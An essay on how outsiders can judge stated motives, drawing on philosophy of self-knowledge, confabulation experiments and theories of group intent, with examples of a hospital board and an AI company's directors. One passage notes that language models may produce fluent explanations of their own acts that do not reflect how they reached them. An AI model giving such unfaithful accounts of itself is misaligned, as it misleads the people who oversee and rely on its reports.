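# How Outsiders Can Judge the Stated Motives of Institutions and AI Systems

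## What a motive is, and when an outsider needs to know it

People and institutions give reasons for what they do, and conversational AI systems now do too. A minister explains a tax, an employer explains a dismissal, a company explains why it delayed a product, and an AI system, when asked, explains why it gave a certain answer. An outsider then has to decide whether the stated reason is the one that led to the act. Philosophers have worked on parts of this problem for centuries and courts for decades, and AI researchers have recently begun to run experiments on it. The problem has become more pressing because the companies that build the most capable AI systems ask governments and the public to believe their reasons, both when they promise caution and when they warn of danger.

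### Four meanings of "the reason"

Suppose a hospital's board closes a small maternity ward. In a press release, the board says the reason is safety: the ward handles so few births that its midwives and doctors get out of practice. The closure also saves a lot of money, and the hospital is running a deficit that year. Local people suspect that money was the real reason. They may be right, but "the real reason" can mean several different things, and each needs its own name.

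The *stated reason* is the one an agent gives, to others or to itself, for its act. Here it is safety, and nobody disputes that the board stated it. A *justifying reason* is a consideration that makes the act right or sensible, whether or not it moved anyone. If mothers and babies do better at the larger hospital half an hour away, that counts in favour of the closure even if no board member thought about it. The money saved might also count in favour, if it goes to other patients. The *motive* is the consideration or desire that in fact moved the board. An *operative reason* is a reason without which the board would have acted differently.

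Philosophers mainly distinguish between "normative" reasons, which favour an act, and "motivating" reasons, for which somebody acts. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives an example of how different the two can be. A finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce obesity among children, which is a good reason to have it. But the minister is corrupt, and she introduces it because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks.

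A motive can also rest on a mistake. Othello kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. She hasn't, so his motive doesn't justify the killing, and it would hardly have justified murder even if she had. Similarly, a board that misread its accident figures could close a safe ward and truthfully say it did so for safety.

Motive and operative reason usually coincide. According to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, some philosophers use "operative reason" to mean the reason in light of which a person acts. The narrower sense is more useful to an outsider because it comes with a test. The outsider can ask whether the board would still have closed the ward if it had been safe but just as costly to run, and whether it would have done so if the ward had been unsafe but cheap.

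| Safe but costly ward | Unsafe but cheap ward | Operative reason |
|---|---|---|
| Board keeps it | Board closes it | Safety |
| Board closes it | Board keeps it | Money |
| Board keeps it | Board keeps it | Both: it took the two together |
| Board closes it | Board closes it | Neither: each was enough alone |

In the last row, both concerns may have moved the board, but neither was operative on the strict definition, because removing just one of them would not have prevented the closure. So an outsider who asks "would they have done it anyway?" and gets a yes has learned that the board did not need safety as a reason, but not that safety played no part.

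### How a stated reason can miss the operative one

The suspicious locals think the board is lying. In their view, the board knows that money decided the matter but says "safety" because the public will accept that reason more readily. A *pretext* is a stated reason offered to hide the operative one.

A speaker can also give a wrong reason sincerely, for example through self-deception. In the minimal description given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), some motivation or emotion leads a person to acquire a false belief and keep it against the evidence, and she may behave in ways that suggest she half knows the truth. In one of the entry's examples, Allison believes that her daughter has no learning difficulties, despite most of the evidence, because she so wants it to be true. A hospital chief executive who thinks of herself as a doctor first and a manager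 second has a similar incentive to remember the accident figures as what persuaded her.

Philosophers dispute whether self-deception involves an intention to deceive oneself, and on some accounts it can begin as ordinary fraud. For example, an official might destroy the records of her own wrongdoing, plant false ones, and then forget having done so. When investigators arrive a year later, she reads the planted papers, believes them, and tells the investigators what she thinks is true.

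*Confabulation* means giving a false account of one's reasons without intending to deceive. In the clinical kind, people with memory impairments fill gaps in their own past. Bortolotti, in *Stranger than Fiction*, gives two necessary features of the everyday kind: the person does not know some of the key causes of her choice, and she makes an ill-grounded claim about them. For example, a board member votes late in a long meeting, swayed more than he noticed by the order of the slides. When asked why, he cites the accident figures because they are the sort of thing that convinces board members. Jefferson (2018), in *Confabulation, Rationalisation and Morality*, describes such explanations as sincerely believed and "normally inaccurate", so some may be right by luck.

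A stated reason can also be true but incomplete. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone vacuums the house early in the morning because she won't have time later, and also because the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. Asked why, she mentions only the time. People leave out much of what moved them whenever they explain anything, usually without intending to. If she mentions the respectable reason in order to hide the other one, though, she is giving a pretext. A person can also see two reasons for an act and do it for only one of them, a point the philosopher Donald Davidson made central to an influential argument in 1963. So even if shortage of time was a good reason to vacuum early, and she knew it was, that doesn't show that it moved her.

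A decision may have no single motive. Four board members vote for closure because they worry about safety, three because of the deficit, and two because the chair wants it. Or one person decides gradually over several weeks, with no single consideration settling the matter. In either case, "We closed it for safety" is inaccurate, but the speaker isn't hiding anything.

Of these cases, only lying is insincere. Evidence that the stated reason was not the actual one is therefore not by itself evidence of a lie, and critics who treat it as such ignore most of the possible explanations.

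### Who is in a position to know

The hospital's critics seem to be at a disadvantage, because an agent seems to know its own motives directly, while everyone else has to infer them from words, conduct and circumstances. Philosophers speak of *privileged access*, a way of knowing one's own mind that is better than, or different in kind from, any that others have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) separates two claims: that self-knowledge is especially secure, and that people sometimes reach it by a method nobody else can use on them. The second claim could be true without the first, since a method that only one person can use might still be a bad one. Most philosophers accept both claims, at least for some states of mind. A minority deny that self-knowledge is special at all, and some well-known psychological experiments have encouraged them.

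What is true of people isn't necessarily true of companies. A company can't introspect. The spokeswoman who explains a decision may not have been in the room when it was made. To find out why it was made, she would ask colleagues and read the minutes, as an outside investigator with the same access would. Her advantage is her access to files and staff. Philosophers disagree about whether, or in what sense, a collective can deceive itself.

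Language models, the computer programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are a stranger case. A language model takes in text and calculates which piece of text is likely to come next. By repeating that step many times, it writes answers, essays or computer code. The calculation depends on billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand.

Training sets those numbers. Developers first run the program on an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people, while an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to improve the program's predictions. Then they train it further on conversations and tasks, adjusting the numbers to make it more likely to give responses that people or automated graders rate highly.

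Both stages give reason for caution about a model's account of itself. Human writing is full of people explaining why they did things, so a model can learn from this alone to produce convincing explanations of its own acts, whether or not they reflect the calculation behind those acts. A grader who sees only the explanation will also tend to reward one that reads well. However, developers can record every step of a model's calculation as it runs, which nobody can do with a human brain. The record is hard to interpret, but it may allow a well-equipped outsider to know more about why a model acted than the model's own reports convey, reversing the usual asymmetry.

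### When the motive matters

Outsiders often don't need to know a motive, so it is worth checking whether it matters before trying to find it. For example, a woman about to give birth wants to know whether the larger hospital is safe and how long the drive takes, and knowing the board's motive wouldn't help her.

Knowing an institution's motives helps an outsider predict what it will do, especially in cases nobody foresaw. If the board closed the ward for safety, we would expect it to pay for ambulances to the larger hospital and to leave alone a ward that is expensive but safe. If it closed the ward to save money, the expensive ward is probably next. Motives matter in the same way for an AI company's safety policy, a published document that says which dangerous abilities the company will test its models for (such as helping to make biological weapons), what protections it will add if it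 finds them, and sometimes when it would hold a model back. The company usually writes the policy itself and can revise it. No policy covers everything, and what the company does in cases the policy doesn't cover, or when following it becomes expensive, depends a good deal on why the company adopted it. An assessor needs to know how the institution's conduct would change if one of its concerns went away. A board that would have closed the ward for either reason alone is fairly reliable in this respect, because it will keep acting on safety after the deficit is gone.

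Motives also matter for praise and blame. A man who rescues a child from a burning house because he expects a reward does the right thing, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows a long tradition, whose most famous member is Kant, in holding that he earns no credit for it. However, the absence of a noble thought at the moment of action is poor evidence of a bad motive. Captain Sullenberger, who landed an Airbus with no working engines without losing anyone, said afterwards that he had not been thinking about the potential loss of life, and suggested that doing so would have distracted him.

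It is worth finding out whether a speaker lied or was sincerely mistaken, if only to decide how far to trust the speaker's other statements. If the board lied about the ward, patients have reason to doubt its infection figures too. If it confabulated, they have reason to doubt what it says about its own decisions, but its infection figures may be as reliable as ever.

Motives matter most when someone asks for power. A trustee who may spend money as she thinks best needs much more trust than a builder on a fixed contract whose work is inspected every week, because the people who appoint her are relying on her future motives in situations they can't list in advance. A company that asks to regulate itself is asking for the kind of trust the trustee needs, and so is a developer who proposes to let an AI system act without review.

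A motive doesn't settle whether a policy is good or a warning is true. Judging a claim's truth solely by where the claim came from is the *genetic fallacy*. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a chapter in a collection on bad arguments, says that a claim's origin may be informative but need not determine whether the claim is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives an example of a related fallacy, the circumstantial *ad hominem*, in which someone dismisses a position because it serves the arguer's interests. Industrialists produce studies showing that pollution from their factories is within the law, and opponents reject the studies as self-serving. The studies are self-serving, but they may also be sound, and opponents can check by examining the method or measuring again. Likewise, the corrupt minister's sugar tax will reduce obesity as much as an honest minister's would.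 An AI company's warnings about its own technology may be a sales pitch, as many people thought in 2026, and still be right about the danger.

Klement, however, in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, sketches cases in which the cause of a belief does bear on whether to accept it. One such case argues from the best explanation of a belief's existence to its likely truth. In the hospital example, the senior doctors say that the ward is unsafe, and the best explanation is that they have seen the figures, so the ward probably is unsafe. A reply can also appeal to the cause of the doctors' claim. If they would have said the same thing whatever the figures were, the argument fails, though this only removes a reason to think the ward is unsafe and doesn't show that it is safe. An outsider who has the figures and can read them may ignore the doctors' motives, but their motives matter more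 to her the less she can check for herself.

If the motive does matter, an outsider can start by asking how much the speaker could know about it, because even a sincere statement is weak evidence if the speaker can't tell what the motive is. With an institution, the outsider also has to ask whose motive is in question. The next steps are to decide how much weight the speaker's words deserve as evidence, and then to compare them with records and later conduct. An AI system's account of itself needs further checks. If the motive is still unknown, the outsider can arrange matters so that less depends on it.

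## How well people know their own motives

Suppose an outsider is sure that the hospital's chief executive is sincere when she says she closed the maternity ward for safety. How strongly her statement supports that explanation depends on how often sincere people are right about their own motives. Philosophers disagree about how people know their own minds. Psychologists have run experiments in which they deliberately influenced people's choices, then compared that influence with the reasons people gave.

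### Access and authority

René Descartes gave the most generous account of self-knowledge. In 1641 he imagined a powerful demon that deceived him about everything outside his own mind. Even if there was no fire in the room, he thought, he certainly seemed to feel warm, and the demon couldn't make that false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection*, philosophers have commonly read him as claiming infallibility, meaning that a person who believes, by looking inward, that she is in a certain mental state must be in it. The argument for such a view is that nothing stands between a sensation and the person who has it. Someone who concludes from a wet pavement that it rained last night may be wrong, because a street cleaner could have wetted it. But if a pain simply is the way it feels, as many philosophers think, a person can't make that kind of mistake about being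 in pain.

Hardly anyone now thinks people are infallible about their own mental states, even pain. The philosopher Paul Churchland imagined interrogators who press a hot iron against a spy's back nineteen times and then secretly switch to an ice cube. The spy, expecting pain, will probably think for a moment that he feels it. People are less reliable about jealousy, which they often fail to recognise in themselves.

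Motives are even harder to know. When the chief executive says "I voted for closure because of safety," she is claiming both that she was thinking about safety and that the thought helped to produce her vote. She could be certain of the first and wrong about the second. The demon argument doesn't rule out that mistake, because she doesn't feel one thing causing another in the way she feels warm.

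Even so, people accept most of what others say about their own minds. If a friend says "I'm in pain", it would be very odd to reply "How do you know?" Philosophers call this presumption *first-person authority*. Jongepier and Strijbos (2015), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on self-knowledge, distinguish it from privileged access, which concerns how well a person knows her own mind. Listeners may take her word because they know she has privileged access, but there are other explanations. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle pointed out that people usually say "I want" to make a request, and it makes no sense to ask for evidence of a request. Others trace authority to social rules about conversation, under which anyone who answers "I believe it's raining" with "No, you don't" has misunderstood how people talk.

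People can be treated as authorities on their own motives even when they don't know what those motives are. Reporters who don't challenge a chief executive's explanation for closing a ward may just be following the rules of polite conversation, so their silence is no evidence that she knows why she closed it. The presumption that a person is right about her own mind is also strongest for what she thinks or feels now, and much weaker for her explanation of a decision she made last winter.

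### Finding out about oneself

Ryle wrote in 1949 that, for facts about oneself and facts about others, "the methods of finding them out are much the same". In his view, a person mainly has more evidence about herself, because she is always there. She hears everything she says aloud and, as Ryle put it, eavesdrops on her silent monologue. He also thought that some things are easier to find out about someone else. On this view, the chief executive might discover that the deficit worries her most by noticing that she always opens the finance papers first, and her secretary might notice it before she does.

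In 2011, Peter Carruthers proposed a psychological mechanism for a view of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that people work out their own thoughts with the same system they use for other people's, rather than with a special faculty for observing their own minds. In his account, this system evolved for dealing with other people, and people only later came to use it on themselves. It interprets sensory information, including mental images and inner speech, in light of the situation.

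Another philosopher, Lawlor, gives an example of what self-interpretation might be like from the inside. A woman called Katherine is standing by her son's crib when the words "have another" run through her head. She can't tell from the words whether she wants another child or is only daydreaming. She imagines holding a newborn, notices that this makes her happy, and concludes that she does want one. Katherine has evidence that nobody else has, but she still has to interpret it and could misread it.

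People sometimes confabulate, giving false motives for their actions with complete confidence. This is much of the case for the view that people interpret their motives rather than simply observe them. Such errors would be hard to explain if people could observe their motives. If they interpret them, we should expect errors whenever the evidence is misleading, and a wrong interpretation may feel no different from a right one. Critics object that people who had to infer their own opinions from clues, as a biographer would, seem to have lost their usual relation to them.

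### Making up one's mind

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe argued that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. In her best-known example, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. If the man picks up margarine and the detective writes "butter", the detective's notes are wrong. But if the man's own list says "butter", the mistake is in his shopping, not in the list. The list expresses his intention, which he knows because he has decided it, not because he has looked in the basket. In the same way, the chief executive can say without checking anything that she is closing the ward to move births to the larger hospital.

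Anscombe also considered a man who signs a petition partly because he admires its promoter. He knows that admiration is no ground for signing, but he is sure that it was one of the things that most influenced him. He may be right. But he would have made the same decision whether admiration had counted for a lot or a little, so he can't tell from the decision alone how much it counted.

Richard Moran's work, mostly from the early 2000s, extends the idea of deciding to beliefs. He starts from Gareth Evans's observation that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you answer by thinking about world politics, not by examining yourself. Moran argues that you are entitled to answer this way because reasoning would be impossible unless people could assume that their reasons shape what they believe. They are therefore entitled to assume it, and to treat the conclusion they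 reach by weighing reasons as what they believe. To show what observation alone would miss, he imagines a person with "self-telepathy", who has complete and perfectly reliable information about her own mental states. According to Moran, she might still lack ordinary people's authority to settle what they think by making up their minds.

Shah and Velleman raised a difficulty with this method in 2005. Thinking about world politics may give you a new belief instead of revealing the one you already had. This often doesn't matter for beliefs about war, but it matters a great deal for past motives. If a reporter asks a board member in June why he voted for closure in January, he may go back over the arguments, find the accident figures convincing, and give them as his reason. He is then telling the truth about what he thinks in June, but the figures may not be why he voted for closure in January.

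A stated motive can be useful to an outsider even when it doesn't accurately explain past behavior. The philosopher Victoria McGeer points out that people who say what they want or believe commit themselves to behaving accordingly, and that they can make their predictions about themselves come true. For example, a hospital chief executive who closes a ward and tells the town she cares about safety has given herself a reason to pay for ambulances, whatever her actual motive for the closure.

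### Four identical pairs of stockings

In the 1970s, two psychologists at the University of Michigan, Nisbett and Wilson, tried to find out how often people get their motives wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes how they posed as consumer researchers in shops and asked passers-by to compare articles of clothing. At one table, 52 people looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the interviewers asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. The interviewers then asked directly whether position might have had an effect, and virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried glance.

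Nisbett and Wilson found this result by accident while trying, without success, to influence people with the smell of the garments. They found a similar effect among 378 people who judged four different nightgowns. They were unsure why it happened, but suggested that people carried over a habit from shopping around, where they hold off on choosing the first things they see.

Their explanation of people's answers has had more influence than the effect itself. They argue that when someone asks why you did something, you probably judge what would be a plausible cause rather than remember how you came to do it. People mention a stocking's knit or weave because those are more plausible reasons for liking it than its place on a table. Similarly, someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people may only be applying the theory that people enjoy parties when they like the guests,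 after quickly checking that the people she most dislikes weren't there.

In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Learning the pair "ocean-moon", for example, made them more likely to answer "Tide" when an experimenter asked them to name a detergent. On average, such pairs doubled how often students gave the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

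People also say they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. For some students, they cut a description of the baby's messy crib. The cut made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage, but 86% of those who read the description said it had added to the impact.

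An older experiment suggests that even people who correctly report what influenced them may rely little on introspection. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for one person to reach both at once. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third said his hint had helped. But before giving that hint, Maier had shown some people a useless one, a weight twirling on a cord. All of them said the useless hint had helped and the real one hadn't.

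The most informative experiment for an outsider is one by Nisbett and Bellows, because it compares people's reports about themselves with the guesses of people who weren't there. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied whether the file said that the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged the applicant in four ways and then said how each of these five details had affected each judgement. A separate group saw no file and answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked her.

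The table gives correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no relation, and a negative number means the two tended to go in opposite directions.

| Judgement about the applicant | Readers' reports against true effects | Readers' reports against outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| How intelligent she is | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.11 | 0.77 |
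| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were very accurate about intelligence, where people share clear ideas about what ought to count, but the outsiders, who had judged nobody, guessed just as well (0.98). On the other three questions, the readers' reports had almost no accuracy, and the outsiders were about as wrong. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a person's report shows she is aware of why she did something only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has only a general description of the situation.

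These findings cast doubt on the chief executive's explanation, but they give her critics no advantage over her. The outsiders in the experiment judged the influences on the readers no better than the readers did. Nisbett and Wilson generally did no better either, and they admit that most of the influences they expected to work had no effect. They found the position effect by counting many people's choices from the same table. A critic who is sure that the deficit caused the ward's closure, but has only that one closure to go on, may be relying on a plausible theory, just as the chief executive is.

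### What the experiments leave standing

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied to Nisbett and Wilson in the same journal in 1978. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, an online index of philosophical writing, they objected to the statistical tests and the definition of causality, and argued that no result could refute the theory. The last objection has some force, because Nisbett and Wilson can count a wrong reason as support and say that a person who gives the right one had a theory that happened to be correct. Their comparison with observers partly answers it, because it would count against them if people consistently explained their own behavior more accurately than observers did.

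The job-applicant study has a statistical problem. Each woman read only one version of the file, so the experimenters could not measure how the spilled coffee had affected any one woman. Instead, they compared the average report with the average effect. A woman who correctly said the coffee had made her warm to the applicant would look mistaken if most readers had reacted differently. Critics who reanalysed the data reported clear evidence that the readers had some access to what had influenced them.

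Nisbett and Wilson also concede that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They acknowledge that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They add that position may have been necessary but not sufficient for many of the choices, in which case a shopper could have been right that something else mattered more.

Another objection is that the shoppers may have correctly answered a different question. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a reassessment of the stocking case, makes a version of this objection, arguing that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes. A shopper can know that she compared the pairs and preferred the last one without knowing what made it appeal to her. If position worked by making the last pair *look* better, then "I chose it because it looked the best" is true but incomplete.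 She is wrong only if she adds that she would have chosen the same pair had it been at the other end of the table. Similarly, a board member swayed by the order of the slides may really have voted because of the accident figures, and still be wrong that he would have voted the same way had he seen them first.

In a 2002 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Wilson accepted that people have privileged access to the causes of their responses insofar as the "conscious self" produces them, and said that the 1977 argument was wrong about such cases. This is a substantial concession, since important decisions often involve a lot of conscious thought. But it is of limited help to an outsider, because a speaker who confabulates also believes that her conscious thoughts produced the decision.

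### Defending a choice one didn't make

The stocking study leaves open the possibility that the reason people gave played some part in their choice. Later experiments by Johansson, Hall and colleagues ruled this out. In one, published in 2005, they showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials they used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People missed most of the switches and readily explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by praising a feature that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this *choice blindness*. Their 2006 paper, *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, notes that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, yet no experimental programme was continuing its work except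 the one Johansson and Hall's group had begun.

A feature of the rejected face can't have caused someone to choose the other one. These experiments therefore show that a person can give a fluent, sincere reason that had nothing to do with her choice, and not notice. They don't show how often this happens without deception, since people have little reason to suspect that a researcher has swapped their photograph, and most decisions involve no such swap.

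The way an interviewer asks also matters. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the task in 2013, but for some choices an interviewer first helped people describe how they had chosen. People noticed the switch more often after this help. An outsider who wants to know about a motive will generally do better to ask "What did you look at first?", which prompts a memory, than "Why did you choose her?", which prompts a justification. Still, someone who notices that she is holding the wrong photograph remembers which face she chose, but may not know what attracted her to it.

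Another psychologist, Emily Pronin, uses the term *introspection illusion* for a difference in how people judge themselves and others. People look inward for signs of their own bias, and if they find none, they conclude that they are unbiased. They judge other people by their behaviour. Suppose a doctor accepts lunches from a drug company. She looks inward and finds only concern for her patients, but a colleague sees that her prescriptions changed after the lunches began. If this kind of bias works unnoticed, she would have found nothing whether or not she was biased, so her clear conscience is very little evidence that she is unbiased. The change in her prescriptions is better evidence, though not conclusive, because the company's drug may be the best one.

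### Keeling's defence

Most of these findings concern causes that nobody would offer as a reason, such as where an item sat on a table. Motives in the ordinary sense are usually considerations that the person thought counted in favour of the act. Keeling (2018), in *Knowing Our Reasons*, argues that people do have a special way of knowing these. In her example, she tells a friend in a supermarket that she expects a sunny weekend because the clouds look fine. She finds out why she expects it by looking outward, as in Evans's example, and asking what justifies the belief. She doesn't have to listen to herself talk or watch herself reach for the sunblock.

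Keeling accepts that at the level of mental processing, self-knowledge may work much like knowledge of other people, but she holds that each person has a method of knowing herself that nobody else can use on her. She also makes the strong claim that anyone who has a reason of this kind is in a position to know that she has it. The stocking study doesn't refute this, since no shopper chose the last pair *for the reason that* it was last. Keeling takes confabulation to show that people feel obliged, as rational agents, to know the basis of their attitudes.

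Her account is convincing for the weather, because the clouds are the only consideration in view and she has no reason to prefer another answer. The method looks much less reliable when a good reason and a less respectable one both favour the same act, as they usually do when outsiders ask about motives. If the chief executive asks herself what justified closing the ward, she will think of safety, even if money moved her and safety merely made the decision easier to defend. The method then gives her a justification, which she may sincerely report as her motive.

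### When to take a person's word

An outsider can separate the claims that the chief executive is well placed to make from those she isn't. She may say that she meant to move births to the larger hospital, that she studied the accident figures the night before the vote, and that the deficit never crossed her mind. These claims are about her intentions, attention and thoughts, and even Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know such things better than observers do. She may also say that she would have closed the ward even if the hospital had been in surplus. That is a claim about which reason led to her decision, and her sincerity doesn't show that it is true. She has to infer it, partly from evidence that others can examine too.

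People judge their own motives more accurately in some circumstances than in others. Nisbett and Wilson expect university admissions officers and car mechanics to be fairly accurate about what influences their judgements, because they learn explicit rules and get regular feedback on whether they follow them. A person may also know of a quirk that no observer would guess, such as hating it when strangers slap her on the back. Or she may belong to a group whose reactions the observer misjudges. For example, a 40-year-old may not realise that an 18-year-old liked a party for its deafening band. Accuracy tends to fall when the cause seems too small or silly to have mattered, or when it was something that didn't happen, such as a warning that never came.

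People's accounts of their own motives also become less accurate with time, because they forget what they used to think. In a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman, high-school students gave their opinions on busing, the transport of children between districts to integrate schools. A week or two later, a student working for the experimenters argued hard against the view that the others in the group held. Most of those who had supported busing ended up opposing it. The experimenters then asked everyone to recall their original answers, and warned that they would check these against the forms. On average, the former supporters recalled having been opponents all along. A note that a board member wrote before the vote to close the ward is therefore better evidence of the board's reasons than the same member's memory a year later.

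As a rule of thumb, a sincere person is a better source than an observer on what she intends, what she noticed and what she was thinking, particularly soon after the event. If a stranger who knew only the general situation would have explained her choice the same way she does, she may well be right about its cause, but her explanation adds little to the stranger's guess. In that case, an observer who can compare many of her choices should usually be believed over her. If she has closed four wards in ten years, all of them expensive, and kept two cheap ones open despite worse accident figures, that pattern is better evidence of her motive than her own account. An observer who has seen only one closure has no such advantage, however obvious the motive seems to him.

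## Whose motive an institution's motive is

A reporter who asks the hospital's chief executive why she voted to close the maternity ward is asking about one person's reasons, but it is less clear what the reporter is asking about when the question is why *the hospital* closed it. If nine board members voted for closure for three different reasons, and the press release gives safety as the hospital's reason, it isn't obvious what would make the press release true.

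Philosophers and lawyers have given three main accounts of an institution's motive. It might be whatever moved the people who made the decision. It might be a reason that belongs to the institution itself, which could differ from any member's. Or there might be no fact about the institution's motive, only facts about the motives of individual members. An outsider who doesn't settle which account to use may look for the wrong evidence.

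### The people who decided

If an institution's motive is just the motive of the people who decided, then "the hospital wanted to save money" is shorthand for a claim about some of its staff or directors. This view is appealing because everyone agrees that people have motives. But we would still need to know which people count and how many of them must share the motive. No majority of the nine-member board shared a single motive. The finance director, who has no vote, may have done more to bring about the closure than any voting member, by drawing up the list of options.

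Some motives also seem too private to count as the institution's. A director might vote to close a hospital ward because she hopes the chair will back her for another term. That explains her vote, but few people would call it the hospital's reason for closing the ward.

### French's corporations

In 1979 the philosopher Peter French argued that a corporation can have reasons and intentions of its own, separate from those of the people in it, because it has an *internal decision structure*. This structure consists of a chart of who may decide what, and rules, including established policies, for recognising when a decision counts as the corporation's. In his example, three executives of Gulf Oil vote on whether the company will join a uranium cartel. They work from reports that have passed through many hands, so any one writer's private reasons have lost most of their influence. If the executives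 follow the rules in voting to join and the decision fits company policy, French says that Gulf Oil joined the cartel for its own reasons, whatever each executive hoped to gain.

Critics such as John Danley replied that official structures don't describe how companies actually decide. This is a serious problem for an outsider. Suppose two founders settle everything over dinner and the board approves it on Thursday. French's method would still produce a "corporate reason" from the chart and the policy manual, but nobody would have acted on it. French's account is better at identifying the reasons a company may properly claim than the ones it acted on.

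### Three directors vote on a pause

Christian List and Philip Pettit have a stronger argument for reasons that belong to the group, which starts from a puzzle about voting. For example, three directors of an AI company must decide whether to pause work on a new model. They agree that the company should pause if the tests show a serious danger and a pause would reduce it, and otherwise carry on. Ben thinks a pause would be useless because a rival would build the same thing. Clara thinks the test results are a false alarm.

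| | The tests show a serious danger | A pause would reduce it | The company should pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Clara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is perfectly consistent. The majority isn't, since it accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found this problem in courts, where it arises only when several judges decide a case together. One majority may hold that a contract forbade an act, and another that the defendant did it, while a third still finds him not liable. Pettit then generalised the problem to any group that reasons from premises to a conclusion, and called it the *discursive dilemma* (Mongin 2018, *Judgment Aggregation*).

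The company carries on if the directors vote only on whether to pause, but it pauses if they vote on the two premises and let the conclusion follow. Each director holds the same views in both cases.

Now suppose they vote only on whether to pause, and the communications office has to explain why the company is carrying on. It could write that the tests found no serious danger, which is Clara's reason, or that a pause wouldn't help, which is Ben's. Either way, the other two directors think the stated reason is false. If it gives both reasons, it describes a view that none of the directors holds.

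If they vote on the premises instead, the company can announce that it paused because the tests showed a serious danger that a pause would reduce. Only Anna believes both parts of this, and the other two think the pause is a mistake, but there is still a good case for calling the announcement true. If all three directors had thought the tests were clean, the company would have carried on, so the danger was a real reason for the pause, even though it made only one director want one. The explanation fits the company better than it fits the directors, which is the best ground for calling the reason the company's own.

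The same test gives a more awkward result when the company carries on. The board would have paused if someone had persuaded Clara of the danger or Ben that pausing would help. Both doubts were therefore operative, though each belonged to only one director. An accurate press release would have to describe both doubts and say that the company would have paused if either director had changed their mind, which companies rarely do.

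Directors may also vote tactically. If the board votes on each premise, Ben can stop a pause he opposes by voting that there is no danger, even though he believes there is. These votes are then good evidence of what led the company to act, but weaker evidence of what its directors think.

A cleverer voting rule won't remove the difficulty altogether. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) discusses a theorem that List and Pettit proved in 2002. It covers procedures that accept any combination of consistent individual opinions, give every member equal weight and treat every proposition in the same way. When the propositions are linked as they are here, any such procedure will sometimes leave the group with judgements that are inconsistent or incomplete. This needn't happen often, and it can't happen under majority voting if the members can be lined up so that, on every question,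 those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. But a group that wants to be consistent in every case has to give up one of the three requirements, for instance by letting some votes override others.

Pettit points out that the problem can also build up over time. A board might vote in January that certain test results would show a serious danger, and in March that a pause would reduce such dangers. If those results arrive in June and most directors oppose a pause, the company must either pause against their wishes or reverse an earlier decision. If it pauses, the directors are acting on the company's position rather than their own. List and Pettit call such an organisation a *group agent*, which roughly means that it forms and acts on its own positions through its decision procedures. In *Collective Wisdom*, List says that expert panels and courts with several judges, for example,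 have the necessary procedures, while a random crowd of pedestrians does not.

### "They", not "it"

In a 1992 article, "Congress Is a 'They,' Not an 'It'", the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued that legislative intent is an oxymoron. Members vote for the same bill for different reasons, and which bill wins can depend on the order in which they vote on the options.

Many lawyers accept at least part of this. According to Manning's *Inside Congress's Mind* (2015), schools of legal thought that disagree about most things share the view that a complex body with many members has no subjective intention on the hard questions that usually reach the courts. This view is limited to those hard questions, so Congress might have meant to regulate vehicles even if it had no view on whether the law covers electric scooters.

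Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, also regards legislative intent as a fiction, but he thinks "they, not it" explains this poorly, because people often act together on a shared intention. In his view, Congress lacks the kind of delegation found in a corporation, where the board can authorise an executive to work out a plan on its behalf that then becomes the company's. If he is right, doubts about the motives of legislatures don't automatically carry over to companies.

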